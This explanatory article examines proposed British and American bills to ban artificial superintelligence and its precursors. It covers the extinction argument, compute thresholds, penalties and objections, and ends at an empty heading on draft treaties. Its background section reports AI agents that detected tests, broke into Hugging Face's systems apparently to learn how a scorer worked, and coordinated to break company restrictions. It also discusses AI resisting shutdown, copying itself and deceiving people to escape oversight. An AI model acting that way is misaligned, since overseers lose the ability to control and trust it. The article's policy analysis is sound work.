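# Regulating technologies expected to lead to superintelligence as possible instruments of human extinction

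## Background: the claimed danger, and how law singles out a technology

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies have said they intend to build one. Since 2023, some lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have argued that building ASI could kill everyone, and that states should therefore control the means of building it much as they control plutonium and nerve agents. These means, or precursors, include large stocks of AI chips, very large training runs, certain capabilities, and AI systems that themselves do AI research.

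People define superintelligence in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition of October 2025, concerns systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. ControlAI's campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, sets a higher bar, requiring systems that outdo any person, company or nation at any task. The British and American bills each have their own wording. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They worry that the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that does research can help to build better AI, which does better research. This runaway process is usually called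 an intelligence explosion.

### The argument for extinction, and the doubts

The argument begins with how AI systems acquire goals. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour rather than programming goals directly, and the reward is a measurable stand-in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rewarding behaviour also does not reveal the goals behind it, so two systems with quite different goals can behave alike in training and differently later. Rendall and colleagues note that testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They cite a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,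 investigated and judged in August 2026 that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test's scorer worked. Those agents were well short of superintelligence, so the case is relevant to the claim about goals but has little bearing on the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligent system.

The next step in the argument concerns power. Whatever a capable system's goal, more resources would help it succeed and a shutdown would get in the way, so it has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown even if its designers never asked for either. People then die because the system takes what they need to live, not because it is malicious. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, finds that 12 of them make this argument, which includes the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. That claim is weaker than it looks, because training does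 not draw goals at random from all possible ones. Anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that the goals training does produce are bad enough to lead to this outcome.

Rendall and colleagues think people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems for bargaining power, or persuade someone to leave it on. If they are right, engineers could not learn from the accident, as they usually do, because it would leave nobody alive. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent, able to improve itself, replicate and resist being shut down.

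Much of this argument concerns superintelligence, which does not exist, so no experiment can settle it directly. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Many of the doubts concern speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects them. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad hold that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, while others point to bottlenecks in computing power and in the physical world, or to limits on how far a system can improve itself. The political scientist James Fearon adds that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.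 If progress is gradual, the "no second try" claim fails, because people will see trouble coming and have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument.

Fearon also asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is or help a legislator define what the statute forbids.

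Other critics accept the premise of superintelligence but question whether it would cause harm. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that economic models of the risk take this harm for granted, and examines what incentives a misaligned system would have to help or hurt people. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few firms, and that an investment bubble with lagging revenues has amplified such talk. Even if warnings of extinction distract from these problems and serve someone's interests, they may still be correct. The claim about lagging revenues is now less convincing, since Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

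The case for a law against precursors to superintelligence depends on two claims. The first is that superintelligence would be lethal, and the second is that the regulated precursor, such as a particular stock of chips or training run, leads to it. Someone can believe the first claim and still deny the second.

### From relinquishment to prohibition

Proposals to stop a technology before it exists are older than the current AI companies. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made one in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, one replicating machine can become many. Joy thought these technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge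 alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely held information.

Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them as too late or too dangerous in themselves. He instead proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of development by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. He recognized that the main practical difficulty was verifying relinquishment, which gets harder as the forbidden work comes to resemble legitimate work, and these technologies were commercial. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better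 course.

Joy feared technologies that need no rare materials or large facilities. Current proposals to control AI chips, by contrast, make sense only if superintelligence needs such materials or facilities, at least for a long time.

Nearly two decades later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the worry a general form. He pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

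- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what the law forbids;
- the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states where vital security interests are at stake;
- people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than extinction. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

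One of Bostrom's examples fits the AI debate closely. In 1942 physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance, and that ten more years of study could have resolved the uncertainty. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. No one wants a catastrophe, but each side's fear of the other makes one more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a race between the United States and China in much the same terms.

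Bostrom was less supportive of relinquishment than Joy. He thought that trying to stop technology altogether was hopeless, and that succeeding would itself be a catastrophe. But he thought narrower restrictions could make sense, for example on laser separation of uranium isotopes, where a slight fall in the price of nuclear energy would hardly make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. Restricting materials works only when they are scarce, however, and no inspectorate could have prevented disaster if nuclear bombs could have been made from glass, metal and a battery.

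The argument reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement proposed no specific policy, so people who otherwise disagreed could sign it.

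The October 2025 statement was stricter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton and Steve Bannon among the first signatories. By late July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The statement does not cover how to recognise prohibited development or what would happen to a state that continued it.

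### How a law picks out a technology

A law that restricts a dangerous technology has to identify it somehow, and four methods are in use.

- A list of items: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has schedules that name sarin and other chemicals.
- A quantity or performance threshold: the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
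- A forbidden purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention also bans every toxic chemical, listed or not, unless the holder keeps it for a permitted purpose and in a fitting quantity. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion.
- A forbidden research aim: at the Asilomar conference of 1975 biologists agreed to "defer" certain high-risk experiments in gene-splicing.

The Asilomar case is an imperfect example. The biologists deferred experiments because they were hazardous and containment could not be guaranteed, not because of the discovery sought. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, regards the deferral as essentially a prohibition, and many countries soon wrote the guidelines into law or funding rules. He says it held because nearly all the biologists worked at public institutions and one meeting could bring together most of the world's leaders in the field, neither of which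 is true of AI.

An inspector can apply a list of controlled substances without judging anyone's intent, but a chemist can evade it by making a new molecule. A size threshold is just as mechanical to apply, but it covers everything above the set size, harmless or not. A rule about purpose covers inventions that nobody foresaw, provided someone can establish the purpose. A ban on a research aim applies earliest, before there is any object to find, so the evidence will consist largely of documents, computer code and testimony.

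Purpose is hard to establish when a technology is dual use, meaning that it has both harmless and dangerous uses. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, was a step towards both nuclear power and the atomic bomb. Joy still thought that nuclear technology could be reasonably separated into civil and military parts, because radioactivity reveals the military part. AI chips are harder to tell apart by purpose, since the same chip can run a hospital's software and train a more capable model on the same day, and it looks identical from outside.

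After defining what a law covers, legislators must decide which kind of rule to apply. A ban prohibits a company from carrying out a very large training run. A licensing rule allows the run once an authority has given permission, usually with conditions. A reporting duty lets the company proceed as long as it tells the authority. An export control requires permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreigners, so it can slow a rival country without restricting the training run at home.

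Regulation between states involves two further tasks, which people often confuse. Verification is finding out whether the other parties comply, for example by counting the chips in a data centre or reading its power bills. Enforcement is any action to prevent, stop or punish a breach, such as cutting off chip supplies or imposing sanctions. States can be good at detecting breaches and still be unable to stop them. Capable domestic policing does not solve this problem because, as Bostrom points out, a government with perfect control of its own territory can still do the dangerous thing itself.

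### Measuring a training run

Most of the proposed thresholds for AI rest on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six, hence the standard approximation:

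training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

For scale, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives estimates of 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train Meta's Llama-3-70B and 2.2 × 10^25 to train OpenAI's GPT-4, both now more than two years old. These are estimates because most companies do not publish how much computation they use in training.

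The constant six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that it usually falls between 5 and 8, depending on the relative amounts of computation the model's parts require. The run above comes to 7.5 × 10^24 operations with a constant of 5 and 1.2 × 10^25 with a constant of 8. A legal limit of 10^25 falls between those results, so legislators who set such a limit also have to specify how to count operations.

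The drafters also disagree on where a limit belongs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that specify thresholds would prohibit training outright above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Training the 100-billion-parameter model would be illegal under the strictest threshold but would use less than a hundredth of the compute allowed under the loosest.

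Compute is a proxy for danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as a pragmatic choice because authorities can quantify it and act before a model exists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would use it only as a first filter, since better data and designs can make a model more capable with no extra compute. Algorithmic progress makes any fixed threshold less reliable over time, so the AI Act lets the European Commission revise its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

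FLOP measures a total amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, the run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 260,000 chip-days, which is 26 days on 10,000 H100s or 260 days on 1,000. A developer with a modest stock of chips can therefore reach a forbidden total by training for longer, which is one reason some drafts limit processing speed as well as total compute. These drafts often express chip stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

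## What the British and American bills would forbid

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British parliament on 8 September. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Both bills would permanently ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors, but they define superintelligence differently and restrict different precursors.

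The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping. The group completed a full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in May 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill that Sobel introduced. That definition differs from the draft's by one word, "capability" in place of "capabilities". Other clauses may have changed more between May and September.

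Senator Bernie Sanders's office argued for the American bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* by citing the discovery in July that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had reached the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face that month and to similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

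### Two definitions of superintelligence

The British draft defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not mention the system's intelligence. The draft's definition of an AI system covers any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which includes nearly all machine learning.

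Under the bill's definition, a system that outdid every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the state, while one that was worse than people at most things but could disable police and military networks might be illegal. This test is reasonable if the worry is loss of control, and courts would not have to measure intelligence, but it departs from what most people mean by "superintelligence". Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment that defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The bill's definition does not require autonomy, so read literally it could include a powerful tool that people direct.

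The American bill would class a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach either level, according to *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, published by the Spanish technology site Teknófilo.

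The sponsors changed the cognitive test in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. The early wording would have banned artificial general intelligence, and a prosecutor could have argued that it banned chatbots already on sale. Under the later wording, a system that only equals human performance falls outside the cognitive test. A court would still have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert.

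### The British precursors

The British draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each class with a different degree of severity.

A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute, meaning the capacity to run calculations on hardware made mainly for AI, and could add other resources later. The draft has no compute threshold and does not ban anyone from owning chips. It lets the Home Secretary designate suppliers of compute, starting with those that hold a large share of the national total. Designated suppliers would have to record who receives their compute, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose, and send the government regular returns. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its chips to commit an offence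 under the Act, much as banks must report suspicious transactions.

A precursor skill is something an AI system can do that signals, as it improves, that superintelligence is getting closer. The Home Secretary would have to list four:

- breaking into computer systems and networks;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
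- developing or procuring high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people.

A skill counts only if the system has it "independently", meaning that people play a nominal part, only supply resources and carry out the system's directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. A system that hires a burglar might meet this definition, but a chatbot that advises one would not.

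Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills. Regulations would specify the precautions, but the draft itself includes some of them. It would require developers to filter their training data, make sure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to a listed skill, and watch for harmless abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones.

An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The one the Home Secretary must list is automated AI research and development, the attempt to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The draft's examples include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, producing training data and designing AI chips. An AI system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no human specified or approved them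 before each material stage. Here the draft goes beyond monitoring and precautions. Like the Asilomar deferral, it bans a research aim, but it also makes intentionally pursuing an accelerant a crime punishable by prison.

### Offences, penalties and inspections in Britain

Under clause 7 of the draft, a person commits the main offence by deliberately doing work meant to build an ASI system or "facilitate" its development, or by recklessly disregarding the risk that their work will have that result. Deploying or operating an ASI system is a separate offence.

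Clause 7 also defines "facilitate" broadly, to include any pursuit of an accelerant and activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. A developer can therefore commit the main offence without having superintelligence in mind. Someone charged with the intentional form of the offence could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research.

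Under the draft, a developer is reckless if its activities carried a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and it ignored that risk or went ahead despite it when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The draft makes that risk much easier to prove by presuming it whenever the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Breaking the prescribed precautions is then enough to establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A court would also consider whether the developer took extra precautions or disregarded warnings and test results.

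The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment, and the same maximum applies to automating AI research. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum is £2 billion. If the offence continued, a court could fine that company about £2.7 million more for each further day. The court must also order that the models, data, code and hardware involved be forfeited, and then destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence.

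Employees could be held personally liable. Anyone who took part in activities that contributed to another person's offence would be treated as having committed it too. An engineer would have a defence only if they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. Judges would consider seniority when sentencing, and the Home Secretary would have to set up protections for whistleblowers and people who report accidents.

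To find breaches, the government could order a "challenge inspection", a term also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems themselves. They could bar the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could also suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that it breaches the Act and risks contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop work for up to six months at a time, even if nobody had broken a rule.

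### The American bill

The American bill also bans what its sponsors call precursor characteristics. Teknófilo lists six capabilities:

- substantially speeding up AI research;
- getting into protected infrastructure without permission;
- resisting shutdown;
- helping someone to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- improving itself autonomously;
- deceiving people to escape oversight.

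Casar told reporters that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to the Common Dreams article *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both bills therefore try to stop AI from taking over AI research, but at different points. The British draft would make the attempt a crime, whereas the American bill, as Teknófilo describes it, would ban the resulting capability. Both lists include some form of manipulation, but only the American list includes resistance to shutdown, and only the British one includes acquiring money.

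The bill's other main measure is a pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train. Officials would adjust that threshold every year. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is estimated to have taken about twice that many operations. The pause would therefore affect the ordinary business of every leading AI company from the day it took effect.

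During the pause, nobody could deploy an advanced system that was not already public. The pause would also ban training, modifying or fine-tuning any advanced system, except to remove precursor capabilities or disable the system. Taken literally, that ban would stop a company from retraining a model already on sale to correct a bias or an outdated medical fact.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had adopted safety rules. As an unintended result, a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department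 could disconnect a model with precursor capabilities from the internet. If it could not verify within 30 days that the developer had removed those capabilities, it would have the model disabled.

The heaviest penalty for an individual is 20 years in prison. Teknófilo reports that this applies to reckless violations by decision-makers at authorised companies and by people outside those companies. Other employees would face a ten-year ban on working in the AI industry, subject to review. This protects a junior engineer much better than the British draft does. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. It could also forfeit assets and intellectual property, and would have a right of appeal.

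Sanders and Casar compare the bill's 20-year penalty to "existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons" but do not name a statute. The closest matches are in Title 18 of the United States Code. Section 831 sets a maximum of 20 years for most unlawful dealings in nuclear material where nobody dies, and section 832 sets the same maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. Developing an atomic weapon is a separate crime under the Atomic Energy Act, which carries a heavier sentence than the bill, 25 years to life.

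Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed legislation on AI, as Gizmodo reported in *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Buildings are easier to find than training runs, but a freeze on construction would still let companies use the chips they have, including for very large training runs. It would also block data centres unrelated to superintelligence. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would mean hundreds of thousands fewer jobs and limit internet capacity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

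### Laws that impose duties at similar thresholds

Existing AI laws also use compute thresholds, but a developer who crosses one takes on duties and may continue working. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

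| Measure | What triggers it | What it does | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (May 2026 draft) | Ability to damage national security by overcoming the state; three classes of precursor; no compute threshold | Bans ASI and automated AI research; monitors compute; requires precautions against four skills | Life imprisonment; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover | Private member's bill |
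| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superhuman performance in most domains, or ability to destroy or disempower humanity; 10^25 operations for the pause | Bans ASI and six precursor capabilities; pauses advanced AI, then licenses it | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Bill in committee |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Requires evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The greater of €15 million and 3% of turnover | In force |
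| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Requires a published safety framework and incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Requires a safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
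| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Required reports on training, security and safety tests | None set in the order | Revoked January 2025 |

The AI Act and the American bill both set a threshold of 10^25 operations, but for very different purposes. If a harmless model crosses it, the AI Act requires the developer to do some extra testing and paperwork, though the developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the American pause, the developer would have to stop. A crude threshold is tolerable when a mistake does little harm, so evidence that 10^25 works well enough for the AI Act does not show that it would work for a ban.

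Some American proposals would impose only conditional prohibitions. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without giving the government information for an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

### A test case: training a model to find software faults

Software security work shows how the two bills would operate, because the ability to find faults in software is useful to attackers as well as to the software's owners. Suppose a lab in London trains a large model to find faults so that software companies can repair them. To confirm that each fault is real, the lab rewards the model for exploiting it on an isolated copy of the program. By the end of training, the model can break into real networks with almost no human help.

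Under the British draft, the model now has a precursor skill if the Home Secretary has made the necessary regulations. The definition covers the ability to gain unauthorised access "independently", even if the model has only attacked copies. A prosecutor who alleged intent would say that the lab designed its rewards to improve hacking, and that improving hacking counts as facilitating superintelligence. The lab would reply that it designed the rewards to improve fault-finding. The draft does not allow the benefits of repairing software as a defence. Since the lab deliberately rewarded successful break-ins, the prosecutor has the better argument.

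If the lab had rewarded only written reports of faults, and the hacking skill had emerged as a by-product, intent would be much harder to prove, so the charge would be recklessness. The rise in hacking skill would trigger the presumption of substantial risk, whatever the lab had wanted, and the case would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. A lab that had followed the prescribed precautions and stopped when its tests showed the skill rising would have a good chance of acquittal. One that had ignored the precautions would probably be convicted of recklessness, and would also have committed a lesser offence that carries only a fine.

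The precautions must stop training from rewarding behaviour that contributes to hacking skill, but hacking consists mostly of finding faults. Unless the regulations made some allowance for defensive work, the lab might have no lawful way to train the model well.

Under the American bill, if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train and the pause was in force, the lab's American counterpart could train it only to remove precursor capabilities or disable it. Any other training would put the lab in breach before anyone measured the model's hacking skill. After the pause, or with a smaller model, the outcome would depend on whether the model could get into protected infrastructure without permission. If it could, the department would order the lab to remove that ability, reckless executives could go to prison, and the engineers would risk a ten-year ban from the industry. Neither Teknófilo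 nor Roll Call mentions an exception for defensive work, though a news summary could easily leave one out.

So the lab's conduct could well be criminal in both countries. In Britain, that depends heavily on what the lab designed its training to do and how careful it was, while in the United States it depends mainly on the model's size and capabilities. Supporters of the bills might accept criminalizing the lab's conduct, because they worry about models that break into networks unaided. But defenders would lose a tool that attackers in countries without such a law could still use.

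### Objections and replies

A person who risks life imprisonment ought to be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, but the British bill's definitions are vague. The offence depends on whether an improvement in a skill is "material". The draft defines this only for the rules on precautions, as an improvement that a suitable expert would consider a "meaningful increase", and not for the far more serious offence in clause 7. Experts could easily disagree about what counts as "material" or "meaningful". The draft also has plain errors. For example, the clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about government reviews instead of the offence, which is two subsections later.

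ControlAI's solution is to leave the detail to regulations. The Home Secretary could prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament which threats each precaution addresses and why the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that assessment at least every six months. This is a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but it answers the objection only once good regulations exist, and even then the prescribed tests would not be conclusive. The American bill also relies on evaluations by a department that does not yet exist. As Teknófilo points out, someone has to measure a dangerous capability before it causes harm.

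The British ban on automated AI research has no minimum size, so it could cover ordinary research. A doctoral student who lets a small model redesign the training of other small models overnight, without approving each change of method, may be pursuing an accelerant, for which the maximum sentence is life. A sensible prosecutor would not bring the case, and a judge would take the student's role into account, but researchers should not have to depend on that. The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but this does not apply to the ban on accelerants.

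Under the draft, one practical way for researchers to stay within the law is to have a person approve the aims and methods before each material stage. That would permit much automation but slow the work. The American pause would not apply to small projects, which fall below its threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sobel made a similar distinction in Parliament, between AI as a technology with "vast benefits" and superintelligence, which would be "an entity in its own right". The distinction is clear enough at the extremes, but the precursors fall in between. An exemption for small-scale research would improve the British bill without weakening it much.

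**A powerful regulator.** Other critics worry about who would hold these powers. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative opinion piece, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to letting a cabinet department decide which systems may proceed. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, though it concedes that these do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its main concern is that politics would influence the department's decisions. The sponsors' safeguard is a board of independent scientists with only an advisory role. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but still called for "a more measured approach". His reservation is harder to dismiss as hostility to regulation, because his group wants Congress to confront superintelligence.

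The British draft applies only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. It would cover a lab that designed and managed a project in London using rented chips in Texas, but not a lab that did everything in Texas. As most of the largest AI companies are American, the British bill on its own could do little to prevent superintelligence. The American bill would stop far more of the world's most advanced work, but it is open to the objection that it would let China take the lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

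In both bills, national law is a first step toward international restrictions. The British bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban that includes inspections and measures to induce other states to join. The government would have to hold a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually on its progress. It would also have to prepare plans, involving the armed forces, for the appearance of superintelligence anywhere in the world. The American bill would make it national policy to seek similar agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad.

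A government required to seek a treaty may not get one, because no parliament can legislate for other countries. The requirement could still matter, since a government that has banned something at home can ask others to do the same without obvious hypocrisy. Whether they would agree and then comply depends on their interests and on what inspectors can check. If they did not, the American bill would impose large costs on American companies and might only delay superintelligence.

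### Prospects in Parliament and Congress

Neither bill was likely to become law in 2026. Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely pass, because parliamentary time is short and they lack government support. The bill falls if the parliamentary session ends before it passes. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. This went somewhat further than the government's position in December 2025, when the technology minister told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and described the role of the government's AI Security Institute as building an evidence base (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).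 Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, says that he belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat. He wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

The American bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Trump has said that his government will "only encourage superintelligence". Sanders and Casar argued that Democrats should prioritize the bill if they won both chambers in the November elections. The bill went to committee and was still there when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in the autumn.

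S. 5493, H.R. 10538 and the data centre moratorium will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first. Sanders and Casar could introduce the same text in the new Congress, where it would receive new numbers and start again in committee.

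## What the draft treaties would require

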